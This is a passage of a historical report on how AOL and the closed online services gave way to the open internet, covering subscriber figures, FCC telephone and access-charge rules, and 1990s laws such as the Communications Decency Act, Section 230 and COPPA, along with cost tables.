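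The membership figures in the filing agree fairly well with what reporters wrote at the time. *Business Week* gave AOL 285,000 members in June 1993, while the company's accounts give 303,000. In a letter reprinted by Slivka, Case announced 1.25 million members in late 1994, which falls between the figures for June 1994 and June 1995.

Later counts are harder to interpret because they include many people who weren't paying. CNNMoney (2003) reported that AOL lost 176,000 American subscribers in the last quarter of 2002, its first quarterly fall, which puts the American peak at about 26.7 million in September 2002. MacTech (2001) reported that 20% of AOL's 23.5 million subscribers got the service free in June 2001, and a later AOL filing confirmed that its totals included free trials and members who paid nothing under retention offers. Paying membership may therefore have peaked somewhat earlier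 and lower than the table suggests.

### Broadband and the merger

AOL's monthly fee had always covered both a connection and the AOL service. Broadband separated the two, because cable and telephone companies owned the wires that carried high-speed connections and sold access to customers directly. A household that bought broadband no longer needed AOL's dial-up numbers and had to decide whether the AOL service alone was worth paying for.

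In December 2002, AOL began asking people who already had broadband from another company to pay an extra $15 a month for its mail, news and shopping, Howe (2002) reported in the *Boston Globe*. This tested AOL's long-standing claim that customers came for its content and services. Many members did keep paying for a while. But in August 2006 AOL made the service free to broadband users, hoping to earn more from advertising, as Next TV explained in *Free AOL for Broadband Subs*. AOL lost 6.3 million American subscribers that year, nearly a third of those it had left, though some of them stopped paying but kept using the service.

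Time Warner owned cable systems as well as magazines and film studios, so the merger should have helped AOL with broadband. AOL announced it in January 2000 and completed it a year later, after regulators attached conditions. AOL Time Warner's *Form 10-K/A* lists the cost of buying Time Warner as about $147 billion. In 2002 the combined company lost $99 billion, the largest annual loss in American history according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), mostly because it wrote down the value of its own businesses. It also had to correct $190 million of improperly booked advertising revenue, most of it at AOL.

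The merger was a disaster for shareholders, but it probably explains little of AOL's subscriber losses. Microsoft had no such merger, yet it told investors in the same quarter that MSN had stopped gaining subscribers because people were losing interest in slow connections. Owning cable lines didn't solve AOL's problem either. The merged company held most of Road Runner, a cable internet provider, but AOL still lost the customers who left its dial-up service for Road Runner, even though they stayed with the parent company.

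Time Warner spun off AOL in December 2009, when AOL had about five million paying users, according to AOL's *Annual Report 2009*. Dial-up supported the company for years afterward. In one quarter of 2014, the division that sold it earned $139 million, compared with $17 million for online publishing, Fortune reported.

Verizon bought AOL for $4.4 billion in 2015 and sold it, along with Yahoo, to the investment firm Apollo in 2021. AOL ended its dial-up service on 30 September 2025. In January 2026 Bending Spoons, an Italian company that buys ageing apps, bought the remaining business for about $1.5 billion. Its chief executive said AOL still had 30 million active users.

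### Competing explanations

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, offered the best-known technical explanation in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He calls a technology generative if a wide range of people can use it, without anyone's approval, to make things its designers never expected. A technology is more generative if it saves people more work, suits more tasks, is easier to learn and obtain, and lets people pass on what they make with it more easily.

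People could add to both the personal computer and the internet without a company's approval. Windows in the early 1990s, for instance, came without the software needed to join the internet over a phone line. Peter Tattam, who worked at the University of Tasmania, wrote a program that made the connection and distributed it himself. A CompuServe member who wanted to add something similar to CompuServe would have needed the company's approval.

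Generativity explains why content grew faster outside the closed services better than it explains what customers chose. AOL had about 60% of America's home internet users in 1998, according to IMD's *Bringing the internet to the masses*, when almost all of them could have used an ordinary ISP and whatever software they liked. Most people wanted content that others had made with open tools, and were happy to view it through a closed program. Zittrain also worried that openness to viruses and spam would push users back towards locked-down devices.

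Economists have put more weight on competition between ISPs. In *How the Internet Became Commercial* (2015), Shane Greenstein argued that the internet grew quickly because many firms could try different ideas at once, with nobody in charge of choosing among them. Ted Leonsis, a senior AOL executive, thought little of such firms. AOL was adding 250,000 subscribers a month, and he told Garfinkel that "Every month we are replicating NETCOM," one of the largest national ISPs. He was right that small ISPs wouldn't outgrow AOL, but their unlimited plans ended its hourly charges. AOL had offered the web for more than a year before it changed its price, so the price cut looks like a response to competitors and not simply a result of opening up.

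Part of the explanation is that users wanted the web and the companies gave it to them, but many newcomers in 1996 had not yet tried it. Pew found that 38% of people who had been online for less than six months had never used the web, compared with 18% of those who had been online for at least two years. Demand seems to have grown largely because there was more on the web, which was itself a result of free publishing.

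Thomas Hazlett, an economist and critic of internet regulation, draws the broader lesson that markets open walled gardens without help from regulators. AOL's history partly supports him. No agency ordered AOL to add the web or drop its hourly charges, and the company told investors in 1996 that it faced no direct regulation beyond the laws that apply to any business. AOL opened up because customers would otherwise have left.

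The claim that the open internet won without help is harder to defend. CERN, a publicly funded laboratory, gave its software away, and federal money paid for much of the work on Mosaic. The closed services also faced pressure from ISPs that reached customers over other companies' telephone lines, on terms that federal regulators had set. Competition opened AOL only where customers had alternatives. They could get web pages from any ISP, but AOL kept its instant messaging closed.

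## What rules governed the networks while the internet opened up?

In the 1990s, the telephone lines that carried internet calls were regulated, but the companies that home users dialled largely were not. No federal agency set prices for AOL or the ISPs, and none of them needed a licence to open. Local telephone companies were common carriers, so they had to serve everybody on published terms, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the state utility commissions supervised their prices. Many of the rules that mattered most to the internet were therefore telephone rules, and the FCC wrote several of them before any household could go online.

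### What the telephone company could not do

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran nearly all American long-distance service and most local service as a regulated monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate it from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The 1956 settlement, a consent decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric but confined the company to regulated communications and made it license its patents to others. When firms such as CompuServe began selling computer time over telephone lines in the 1960s, the decree kept AT&T, which owned most of those lines, from competing with them.

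AT&T's tariff, the schedule of terms it filed with the FCC, still banned customers from attaching any device that AT&T had not supplied. *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) traces the end of the ban to the Carterfone, which Thomas Carter invented in 1959. It connected a telephone to a two-way radio so that someone in the field could talk to someone at a desk. AT&T warned customers that they would face penalties for using it. Carter brought an antitrust suit, the court referred the dispute to the FCC, and in 1968 the FCC struck the ban from the tariff. Customers could then attach their own equipment if it did not harm the network.

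The telephone companies were slow to change their terms, so in 1975 the FCC adopted technical standards for attached devices, known as Part 68. A manufacturer whose product met them did not need a telephone company's consent to sell it. Oxman, an FCC lawyer, thought that without Part 68 the internet would probably have been unable to develop. Slower and more expensive growth seems more likely, because people could already send data through a cradle that held the telephone's handset against a small speaker and microphone, and telephone companies rented out their own modems. But the cheap modems that home users bought in the 1990s did depend on the customer's right to plug them in.

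### Basic and enhanced services

The FCC also had to decide whether a company that sold computing over a telephone line was a kind of telephone company. It opened an inquiry in 1966. Bernard Strassburg, the official behind it, recalled in History of Computer Communications that the staff had "sensed enough ferment" to raise the question formally. Two more inquiries followed, and lawyers call the three the Computer Inquiries.

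In its first Computer Inquiry, which ended in 1971, the FCC decided that data-processing firms did not have to follow common-carrier rules, because many firms already sold such services and others were free to enter the market. The FCC was more worried about telephone companies that wanted to sell data processing, since they could give rivals bad lines or use their telephone income to undercut them. It made them run any such business through a separate company and offer competitors the same lines, service and repairs as that company received.

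*The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) explains why the FCC had to start again after its first inquiry, which separated computers that ran the telephone network from computers at the ends of the lines. The second inquiry, which finished in 1980, classified services instead of machines. A basic service only moves information from one place to another. An enhanced service uses a computer to change the customer's information, add to it, or let the customer work with stored information. The FCC regulated only basic services.

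The third inquiry, in the 1980s, let telephone companies bring their data businesses back in-house under accounting rules and other safeguards. They still had to sell basic service to competing data firms at published rates. The court settlement that broke up AT&T in 1984 also kept the new regional telephone companies, the "Baby Bells", out of information services until 1991.

Oxman compares the telephone line to an oil pipeline, which carries whatever goes in without changing it, and the ISP to a refinery along the route. AOL and CompuServe were refineries in this sense too. The Computer Inquiries were access rules, which require a network's owner to let others use it, but they applied only to the telephone companies. AOL could rent lines on the same terms as any other business, and had no duty to carry a rival's content or let outsiders into its chat rooms.

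### What a minute online would have cost

Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies an access charge for every minute of a call, at both ends. *Telco Terrorism*, a *Wired* article by McCullagh (1997), puts the 1984 charge at roughly 5 cents a minute. The money helped keep down the price of a household line.

In 1983 the FCC decided that enhanced services would not pay access charges. It treated them as ordinary business customers, who rented lines for a flat monthly fee and paid nothing for incoming calls. The FCC justified this as a temporary way to spare online services a sudden jump in costs. In 1987 it proposed to end the exemption, and opponents called the plan the "modem tax". Operators of small bulletin boards flooded the agency with faxes, while IBM, Digital and CompuServe recruited members of Congress. The FCC dropped the proposal in 1988, citing rapid changes in the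 industry, but did not promise that the exemption would last.

The exemption covered only the ISP's end of the call. For callers, most states required telephone companies to offer unlimited local calls at a flat rate, as the FCC's *No Consumer Per-Minute Charges to Access ISPs* explains. ISPs put their modems within local calling distance of as many homes as they could. Under the two policies, neither the caller nor the ISP paid more in telephone charges for an extra hour online.

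In the late 1990s a household telephone line cost about $20 a month, and an unlimited ISP plan cost $19.95. Pacific Bell estimated that internet users spent 45 minutes a day online, according to a news article that Storren (1997) reposted. That makes 1,350 minutes, or 22.5 hours, in a 30-day month, close to the 23 hours that AOL's members averaged after it switched to a flat price. In 1996 the Baby Bells wanted a charge of around 3 cents a minute, which would have come to about $40 a month at that usage. By the following spring they were asking for a penny or less, which would have come to at most $13.50.

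| Monthly bill | No charge | 1 cent a minute | 3 cents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Unlimited ISP plan | $19.95 | $19.95 | $19.95 |
| Access charge at 45 minutes a day | $0 | $13.50 | $40.50 |
| Total | $39.95 | $53.45 | $80.45 |
| Total at two hours a day | $39.95 | $75.95 | $147.95 |

The table assumes that ISPs would have passed on the whole charge, as Praxagora (1997) also expected, and that customers would not have cut their hours, though many surely would have. At 3 cents a minute, an ISP would have owed $40.50 for an average customer who paid it $19.95, so it could not have kept selling unlimited time at that price. Unlimited plans at that price had forced AOL to give up hourly billing in December 1996.

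British users paid by the minute for local calls and went online much less than Americans. Oxman reports that American ISPs took in over $15 billion in 1998, against $4 billion in all of Europe. Per-minute charges explain only part of that gap. A leased line carrying one megabit a second could also cost a British ISP more than $64,000 a year, tens of thousands of dollars more than in the United States.

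### The fight over the exemption in 1997

The Baby Bells had a real engineering complaint. They had built their exchanges on the assumption that about one in eight customers would be on the phone at once and that calls would usually last a few minutes. Bell Atlantic found that internet calls averaged 18 minutes and voice calls 5. It calculated that each line into an ISP cost it $75 a month and brought in $17, and it warned that jammed exchanges could block emergency calls. Its chief lobbyist, Ed Young, told McCullagh, "Internet welfare has to stop."

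AOL, CompuServe, Intel, IBM and Compaq formed the Internet Access Coalition in the autumn of 1996 to answer these claims. CompuServe estimated that access charges would raise its telephone costs from $36 million to $367 million. The increase would have equaled more than half of its $583 million in annual sales.

A study commissioned by the coalition and summarised in *Digital Tornado* (Werbach, 1997) found that the congestion was local and easy to fix. It also estimated that the telephone companies earned about $1.4 billion in 1995 from second lines that households ordered for going online, six times what the companies' own research arm said the necessary upgrades would cost. Pacific Bell was meanwhile offering five months of free internet access to customers who ordered a second line.

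Each side had paid for its own numbers. The most neutral evidence came from an industry council that tracked telephone failures. Among outages above its reporting threshold, it had found none caused by internet use, though Pacific Bell reported brief failures in Silicon Valley.

In December 1996 the FCC said it was inclined to keep the exemption and invited comments. A chain e-mail then circulated among internet users. The copy in *Unsubstantiated Rumor*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, warned that local telephone companies had asked the FCC for per-minute charges and gave an address for complaints. McCullagh put the response at 300,000 messages, most in the first half of February. Munro (1999), in *Playing Offense and Defense*, reported that AOL had helped generate 400,000. The two figures may cover different periods, since messages were still arriving two years later.

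The FCC kept the exemption in May 1997. It thought the internet might have grown more slowly if online services had paid access charges since 1983. It also found that the charges exceeded the cost of the service and suited voice calls better than data. The FCC had leaned this way before the e-mails came, so the e-mails probably did more to make a reversal difficult than to change anyone's mind. The Baby Bells had already dropped their price from 3 cents to a penny after the coalition published its study.

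Some economists and lawyers made serious arguments against the exemption. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1998) compared it to tax relief on home mortgages, a preference for one class of customer that skews investment. On this view, cheap calls over the old voice network were delaying the move to faster networks. Sidak and Spulber (1998) went further in *Cyberjam*, arguing that the FCC had no lawful power to make telephone companies subsidise ISPs.

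Werbach, then the FCC's counsel for new technology policy, admitted that the economic case for usage charges looks compelling at first, because heavier use costs the network more, and if heavy users don't pay for it, everyone else does. He countered that teenagers and customer-service centres also tie up lines, and nobody had proposed a special rate for them. He was open to other kinds of pricing, such as a charge only on people connected for more than 200 hours a month.

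Whoever was right about the subsidy, the exemption is a poor example of government not intervening. It helped ISPs only because regulators controlled the price of a telephone line. Without that control, the Baby Bells could have charged ISPs by the minute.

### The government's own network

Public money also built much of the early internet. The Defense Department paid for the ARPANET, which connected its first four sites in 1969. From the second half of the 1980s, the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for a national backbone, the long-distance lines that joined regional and university networks. According to Werbach, the NSF raised the backbone's speed in two steps, from 56,000 bits a second to 45 million.

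The NSF allowed only research and education traffic on its backbone, but commercial mail could cross it by special permission, which is how CompuServe got its gateway in 1989. The ban explains Steve Case's recollection that AOL could not legally connect to the internet, but it applied only to the NSF's own lines. Private companies could build separate networks with the same protocols, and several did. In 1991 three of them set up the Commercial Internet Exchange, where they could exchange business traffic without using the NSF's backbone.

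Congress loosened the restriction in 1992 by letting the NSF support networks that also carried commercial traffic, provided that this made them more useful for research and education. To prepare to close its own backbone, the NSF then sponsored exchange points where competing private backbones could connect, and gave the regional networks shrinking subsidies to buy connections from private carriers. It shut the backbone down on 30 April 1995.

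The backbone could also have been privatised by selling it to one company, and rivals had feared something close to that. They complained that ANS, which ran the backbone for the NSF and which AOL later bought, could sell commercial service over the same lines. Once the exchange points were running, an ISP could choose among several backbones. No FCC rule required the backbone companies to connect with one another, and they did so by private contract.

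### The Clinton framework

In July 1997, two years after the handover, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. White House adviser Ira Magaziner led the work. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (Rinehart, 2024) reprints the framework's five principles. Under these principles, the private sector should lead, and governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. Any necessary law should be simple and predictable. Governments should recognise that rules made for telephones, radio and television might not suit the internet, and they should treat online commerce as a worldwide market.

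The framework was less hands-off than its first principle implies, since it made government responsible for ensuring competition, preventing fraud, and protecting privacy and intellectual property. Congress had already stated a similar preference for limited regulation in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, whose Section 230 also limited online services' liability for what their users post.

The framework probably came too late to deserve much credit for the internet's victory over the closed services. By the time it was published in July 1997, AOL had offered the web for about two years and a flat price for seven months, and Microsoft had already released its web-based MSN. The framework put an existing policy in writing and gave investors reason to think it would probably continue, which may have mattered more to online shops than to AOL.

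### Restraint or rules

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long argued that innovators should not need permission, gives most of the credit to government restraint. Rinehart agrees, writing that American platforms flourished because government kept to a few basic tasks. There is good support for this view of online services. Oxman counted more than 6,000 ISPs in 1999, some with only a few hundred customers. Firms that small could hardly have hired lawyers to file tariffs with the FCC.

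Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, is the best-known advocate of the view that regulation helped the internet grow. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) argues that the internet was "not born in a regulatory vacuum" and that it relied on public funding, the 1956 decree and the telephone companies' duty to carry everyone's traffic. Cannon concludes more modestly that the FCC did not invent the internet but contributed to its success.

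In 1997 Werbach called limited government intervention a major reason for the internet's rapid growth, but in the same paper he wrote that regulatory decisions had a "profound influence" on its economics. The two views are compatible because they concern different layers of the network.

| Layer | Who supplied it | Federal rules in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | Local telephone companies | Serve everyone, accept customers' own modems, sell lines to rival data firms on equal terms |
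| Backbone | The NSF, then private carriers from 1995 | Limits on commercial use until the handover, private contracts afterwards |
| Online service | AOL, CompuServe, ISPs | No control of prices, entry or choice of customers |

Without the rules in the first row, a local telephone company could have refused outside modems, charged ISPs by the minute and exempted its own online service from that charge. An ISP would then have gained little from being unregulated. If those rules had stayed in place but every ISP had been treated as a telephone company, customers could still have used any modem they liked, but they would have had far fewer ISPs to call.

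Some of the remaining disagreement is about terminology. Oxman calls Carterfone deregulation because it removed a restriction on customers. AT&T would have called it regulation because the FCC was telling it what to allow on its own network. Both descriptions are accurate. The ban that the FCC removed had legal force only because AT&T had filed it with the agency as part of a tariff.

Advocates of restraint can fairly argue that access rules were necessary because government had protected AT&T's monopoly for so long. That weakens the case for such rules in markets where several networks compete. But the rules still helped ISPs in the 1990s, when most towns had only one local telephone company.

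AOL's lobbying followed the same division between layers. According to Munro's account of its work in Washington, the company opposed a bill on children's data and another on gambling, both of which would have regulated online services. But it wanted government to act on the underlying network. It fought for the exemption at home, and its European subsidiary lobbied for limits on the price of internet calls.

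Cable disrupted this arrangement because cable companies had no duty to carry other firms' internet services, and early in 1999 the FCC twice declined to impose one. AOL then backed the cities that were trying to make AT&T, which by then owned cable systems, share its lines.

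## Which precautionary rules were tried in the 1990s, and whom did they favour?

Congress came closest to a precautionary rule for the whole internet with the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996 as part of the Telecommunications Act. It made it a crime, punishable by prison, to knowingly put indecent material where a minor could see it, even if no minor ever did. A week later a federal judge blocked part of the Act, and the Attorney General agreed not to start prosecutions under the rest until a full court had ruled, so the Act never had a chance to change the market. But the lawsuit against it produced sworn evidence, including from AOL's lawyer, about what compliance would cost and who could manage it.

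### The offence and the defences

The Act created two main offences. One was knowingly sending an indecent message to someone the sender knew was under 18. The other was using an online service to display sexual or excretory material in "patently offensive" terms, judged by community standards, "in a manner available" to a minor. Each carried up to two years in prison. *truth, justice, and a little bit of sex chat* (2025), an online copy of two chapters from a book about AOL's early years, puts the maximum fine at $250,000.

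The display offence reached much further, because minors could open almost any page on the web. Obscenity and child pornography were already illegal, so the new law mattered mainly for material that adults could lawfully read. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which led one of the two lawsuits, feared prosecution for posting a 1978 Supreme Court decision that reprints a comedian's routine about seven words banned from the airwaves. Its website ran a quiz asking visitors to name the seven words, and 337 of the 3,462 answers it received in February 1996 were right.

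A publisher could defend itself by showing that it had taken "reasonable, effective, and appropriate actions" in good faith to keep minors out, or by requiring a verified credit card, a debit account, or an adult access code or identification number. A separate clause protected companies that only connected customers to a network they did not control.

### Who could use the defences

A three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania heard evidence that spring and found that people who ran mailing lists, newsgroups and chat rooms had no reliable way to tell how old their readers were. A website could at least show visitors a form and have a program on its server check the answers. But Visa and Mastercard did not yet consider the internet secure enough for verifying cards, so a site had to check each card number separately by telephone line. One author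 who sold books from her website paid $1 per check, which her sales could cover.

The government suggested that publishers could instead label indecent pages with a tag, "-L18", which software on a family's computer would block. Its expert had devised the tag for the hearing, and no browser recognised it. Publishers would also have had to review everything they had online to decide what to label. HotWired, the online sister of *Wired* magazine, had about 10,000 pages. Critical Path, which posted safer-sex advice for people at risk of AIDS, had one full-time and one part-time employee.

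Commercial pornographers were in a better position, since most of them already took credit cards. Judge Stewart Dalzell wrote that they would have to remove or cover their free sample pictures but could otherwise carry on, while many free sites and discussion groups would shut down. He expected the internet to end up like broadcasting and print, where people with more money have more influence. *Brief of Appellees American Library Association, et al* (Ennis, Kappler and colleagues, 1997), filed in the Supreme Court for the group of plaintiffs that included AOL, argued that websites that charged for access were the only publishers with a practical way to check ages.

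Among the companies that connected people to the internet, the Act favoured ISPs most. Most members of the Commercial Internet Exchange, the ISPs' trade association, only carried other people's traffic, which the clause on connections clearly covered. AOL, by contrast, kept message boards and chat rooms on its own computers. The Citizens Internet Empowerment Coalition's *Speech of the Plaintiffs and the Impact of the Act* reproduces a section of the complaint in which AOL and the other services worried that the clause would protect them only when they connected subscribers to someone else's network. ISPs that hosted websites or newsgroups shared some of this risk, but those that sold only a connection were less exposed than AOL.

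### What age checks would have cost the ACLU

The ACLU opened its website in February 1996 and had visits from about 67,000 different computers that month. Its associate director, Barry Steinhardt, asked the company that hosted the site what it would charge to check a credit card for each visitor and issue a password. The company quoted about $10,000 to build the system and $2.00 for each new person registered. Steinhardt, in *Declaration of Barry Steinhardt*, calculated the cost for February as follows:

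67,000 × $2.00 + $10,000 = $144,000

That is $2.15 a visitor. The ACLU had budgeted less than $75,000 for the year to run both its website and its AOL area. The table applies the same two prices to sites of other sizes.

| New visitors | Set-up cost per visitor | Registration cost per visitor | Total per visitor | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 | $12,000 |
| 67,000 | $0.15 | $2.00 | $2.15 | $144,000 |
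| 1 million | $0.01 | $2.00 | $2.01 | $2.01 million |

People who expect regulation to favour large firms usually have the set-up cost in mind, because a large firm can spread it over more customers. Here the set-up cost would have ruined a site with 1,000 visitors, but for a site the size of the ACLU's it was only 7% of the bill. Most of the bill came from the $2.00 charge for each reader. A free site had no income to cover that charge, so each new reader made its position worse, while a site that charged $10 a month could recover it in the first week.

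Size did help in another way. A large card-processing firm told Steinhardt that it might eventually offer instant checks for $0.25 to $2.00 each, and that an organisation with as little business as the ACLU would pay close to the top of that range. The system would also need at least $100,000 of development, a $15,000 server and a leased telephone line costing $1,200 to $3,000 a month. Checking 67,000 people in the first month would cost $252,000 at the highest prices and about $133,000 at the lowest. At the lowest prices, later months with the same number of new visitors would cost about 27 cents a person.

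The ACLU's 1996 press release, *Barry Steinhardt asks three-judge panel "Is Cyberspace Free?"*, gave $144,000 as a monthly cost, but the ACLU would have paid the $10,000 only once and the $2.00 once per person. Under cross-examination, Steinhardt agreed that the figure included everyone who looked at the home page and went no further. The ACLU might have saved money by checking ages only for its riskier pages. But the estimate also leaves out whatever a bank would have charged to verify a card without a sale, because Steinhardt could not find a bank that would do it. Even a tenth of the estimate would have taken about a fifth of the ACLU's annual online budget.

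Checks also drive readers away. HotWired stopped requiring visitors to register with a password in August 1995 and made registration optional. Its chief executive, Andrew Anker, testified that about five times as many people then visited without a password as with one. Some of them would presumably have registered if they had to, so a compulsory check would have turned away at most five in six visitors. HotWired depended on advertising, so fewer readers would have meant less revenue.

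### What AOL had already done

William Burrington, AOL's assistant general counsel and chief lobbyist, was the first witness on 1 April. He testified that nobody could join AOL without a credit card or, in some cases, a checking account (transcript of that day's hearing, *American Civil Liberties Union, et al v. Janet Reno*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1996). New members also had to certify that they were over 18. AOL had done this for years because it needed to collect its bills.

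AOL had about five million members by then and already held their payment details, so it would not have needed to register them. Even if it had, registering them all at the price quoted to the ACLU would have cost $10 million, less than 1% of AOL's revenue for the year to June 1996. AOL also had about 20 lawyers and 50 to 60 full-time staff to enforce its rules.

Even so, a credit card showed only that an adult was paying, and a child might be at the keyboard. Each account could have up to five screen names, and parents gave some of them to their children. A parent could bar a child's screen name from chat rooms and newsgroups, but AOL had no equivalent control for the web until later that year. In March 1996 an adult member copied screen names from a children's chat room and e-mailed sexually explicit pictures to them. When Judge Ronald Buckwalter asked whether AOL met the good-faith defence,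 Burrington answered, "we're not sure, we don't know."

Members who published web pages through AOL were no better able to check visitors' ages than the smallest independent sites, because AOL's servers could not run the necessary programs. The ACLU could not screen visitors to its area on AOL either, because only AOL controlled access. But everyone AOL admitted had an account with a payment method, which might have made AOL more attractive to publishers who could not afford their own age checks.

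### Why AOL fought the Act

AOL could comply more easily than free websites, but it still sued. Its co-plaintiffs included CompuServe, Prodigy, Microsoft, Apple and the ISP Netcom, as well as libraries and newspapers.

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. It gains when:

customers won from rivals × profit on each > cost of complying + business lost + expected penalties

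Chat was the AOL business at risk. Members could set up private rooms that AOL's volunteers did not patrol, and according to *truth, justice, and a little bit of sex chat*, neither CompuServe nor Prodigy had anything like them. In October 1996 *Rolling Stone* estimated that sexual chat brought AOL up to $7 million a month, assuming it made up half of all chat. Steve Case said the true share was lower. AOL had also quietly studied opening a paid channel for adult content, but never went beyond research.

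AOL would have needed about 700,000 extra members paying the minimum $9.95 a month to replace the $7 million in lost monthly revenue. It gained only 400,000 net members in the quarter ending June 1996. The loss would surely have been smaller, because adults would have kept some of their chat rooms, but the calculation shows how many customers a rule must take from rivals to make up for the revenue it loses.

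AOL would not have won those members easily. Its main rivals in 1996 were ISPs, which the Act largely spared, and a member who found AOL's chat rooms too tame could have used an ISP to reach sites abroad. The publishers with the most to lose were free websites, which were not straightforward competitors of AOL. AOL sold access to them, so its own service would have been worth less if they closed. Its executives also had to consider the risk of prison under a law whose key terms they could not define.

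Prodigy had already taken precautions voluntarily. In the early 1990s it set up message boards for adult topics called "Frank Discussions" and used credit card checks to keep children out. Its owners found the boards too racy and closed them within two months. Prodigy also checked every message before posting it and did not offer chat. A senior Prodigy executive later blamed this caution for AOL's success. That explanation is probably too simple, because Prodigy had other problems, including its price rises. But AOL's management had good reason to think that strict supervision would put customers off.

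AOL sought a version of the law that suited it. Senator Jim Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, first proposed the bill in 1994 and reintroduced it on 1 February 1995, Burrington's first day at AOL. Some civil-liberties groups thought Exon's opponents should let a plainly unconstitutional bill pass and then defeat it in court. Burrington felt AOL could not take that risk and negotiated with Exon's staff, as the other online services did. When Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, brought Exon's counsel a protest letter signed by dozens of organisations, the counsel pointed out the companies on it that had already come to negotiate.

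In March 1995 Exon revised his bill so that online services would not be responsible for content they had not created. This would have removed most of AOL's risk but not that of the ACLU or Critical Path. Anti-pornography campaigners were furious and got much of the protection removed, which is partly why AOL came to court as an ally of small publishers.

AOL and other online services argued that, instead of the Act, parents should decide what their children saw, using blocking software that the services gave away. The software was crude. A filter set to block "sex" could also block Sussex and Essex. But AOL already had parental controls, so this alternative would also have required it to build nothing new except an extension to the web, which it was already working on.

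### How the case ended

The Philadelphia judges blocked the Communications Decency Act's indecency provisions on 11 June 1996, and the government appealed. Burrington spoke for AOL outside the Supreme Court after the argument in March 1997, while a protester shouted that AOL's controls did not work.

In *Supreme Court Decision Striking Down the CDA* (26 June 1997), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in protecting children, but held that the Communications Decency Act suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to send and receive. It also held that age verification was not economically feasible for most noncommercial publishers. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for seven of the nine justices, and the other two agreed in part. The Court left in place the ban on obscenity, which had never had constitutional protection.

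The government had also argued that the Act would help the internet grow, because indecent material was driving people away. The justices found this "singularly unpersuasive", given how fast the internet was growing without the Act.

### Liability for what users post

Courts were meanwhile deciding whether an online service was liable for its users' libels, and two New York rulings reached opposite results. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a company sued over a newsletter on one of CompuServe's forums. The judge compared CompuServe to a bookshop, which is liable only if it knows or should know what is in the books, and CompuServe won. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage firm whose founders later pleaded guilty to fraud sued for $200 million over anonymous messages accusing it of fraud. Because Prodigy had advertised itself as a family service and removed messages that broke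 its rules, the judge treated it as a publisher, liable for everything on its boards.

Under the *Stratton Oakmont* ruling, a service could escape liability by reading everything or by editing nothing. Burrington testified that AOL members posted 200,000 to 250,000 messages a day on its boards. At ten seconds each, reading a day's 225,000 messages would take 625 hours, or 78 eight-hour shifts, and AOL had at most 60 people enforcing its rules. Someone running a hobby bulletin board with 200 messages a day could read them all in about half an hour. Reading messages was therefore no harder, in proportion, for a small service than for a large one, but paying for a lawsuit was much harder, since a libel claim against a hobbyist could be as large as one against AOL.

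Congress removed the dilemma with Section 230, which Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden had proposed in response to the Prodigy case. A service would not count as the publisher of what its users wrote, and it could remove material in good faith without becoming responsible for the rest. Section 230 became law in the same part of the Act as the indecency rules, but it survived because nobody challenged it in the Philadelphia case.

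AOL soon needed Section 230's protection. In 1995 someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and sued AOL for being slow to take the messages down. In AOL's court filing, *Memorandum in Support of Defendant's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings*, Kline, Carome and colleagues (1997) argued that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for content that others had provided. A federal appeals court agreed that November and read the protection broadly. AOL, which had spent two years fighting the other half of the decency law, became the first large company to win a major case under Section 230.

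Section 230 gave the most protection, in dollars, to services with the most messages. But it also let newcomers open discussion sites without hiring reviewers or buying insurance against lawsuits over users' posts, a larger benefit relative to a small firm's budget.

### Children's data

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 survived, and is the decade's best example of what such a rule does in practice. It requires commercial sites aimed at children under 13, and other sites that know they are dealing with a child under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission's rules, which took effect in April 2000, let parents consent by returning a signed form, using a credit card in a transaction or telephoning trained staff, among other methods.

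According to Munro's account of its lobbying, AOL opposed a bill on children's data, although it was as well placed as anyone to comply with such a law. A parent with a credit card had opened every family account and had to create the child's screen name, whereas an independent children's site had to find a parent and persuade them to fill in a form.

Some smaller sites dropped services rather than comply. Zeeks.com, which ran games and chat for children, closed its chat rooms and e-mail in 2000. It estimated that complying would cost about $200,000 a year, including chat-room supervisors and staff to process parents' forms. Many general sites barred anyone under 13, which was cheap but did little to stop children who lied about their age. The commission told Congress in 2007 that the law had not, on the whole, reduced what children could find online. The law probably favoured companies that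 already had a relationship with parents, but only in the market for children's services, which was a small part of the web.

### Telephone calls over the internet

In March 1996 a trade group of long-distance telephone companies, America's Carriers Telecommunication Association, asked the FCC to stop firms from selling software for voice calls over the internet. It argued that these firms were providing telephone service without the licences and tariffs required of carriers. Its members also had a commercial grievance, because they paid access charges and internet callers did not.

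Under the petition, a programmer would have needed a carrier's legal status to publish a program. AT&T already had that status, but the petitioners were mostly small resellers of long-distance service. Small firms in an old industry were therefore trying to keep out small firms in a new one. The FCC took comments and never granted the request. In a 1998 report to Congress, it left calls between computers alone but suggested that some services connecting ordinary telephones over the internet might count as telecommunications.

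The table sets the four rules side by side.

| Rule | What it required | Who could comply | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act (1996) | Keep minors away from indecent material, or check ages | Sites that already charged for access, and AOL in part | Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 |
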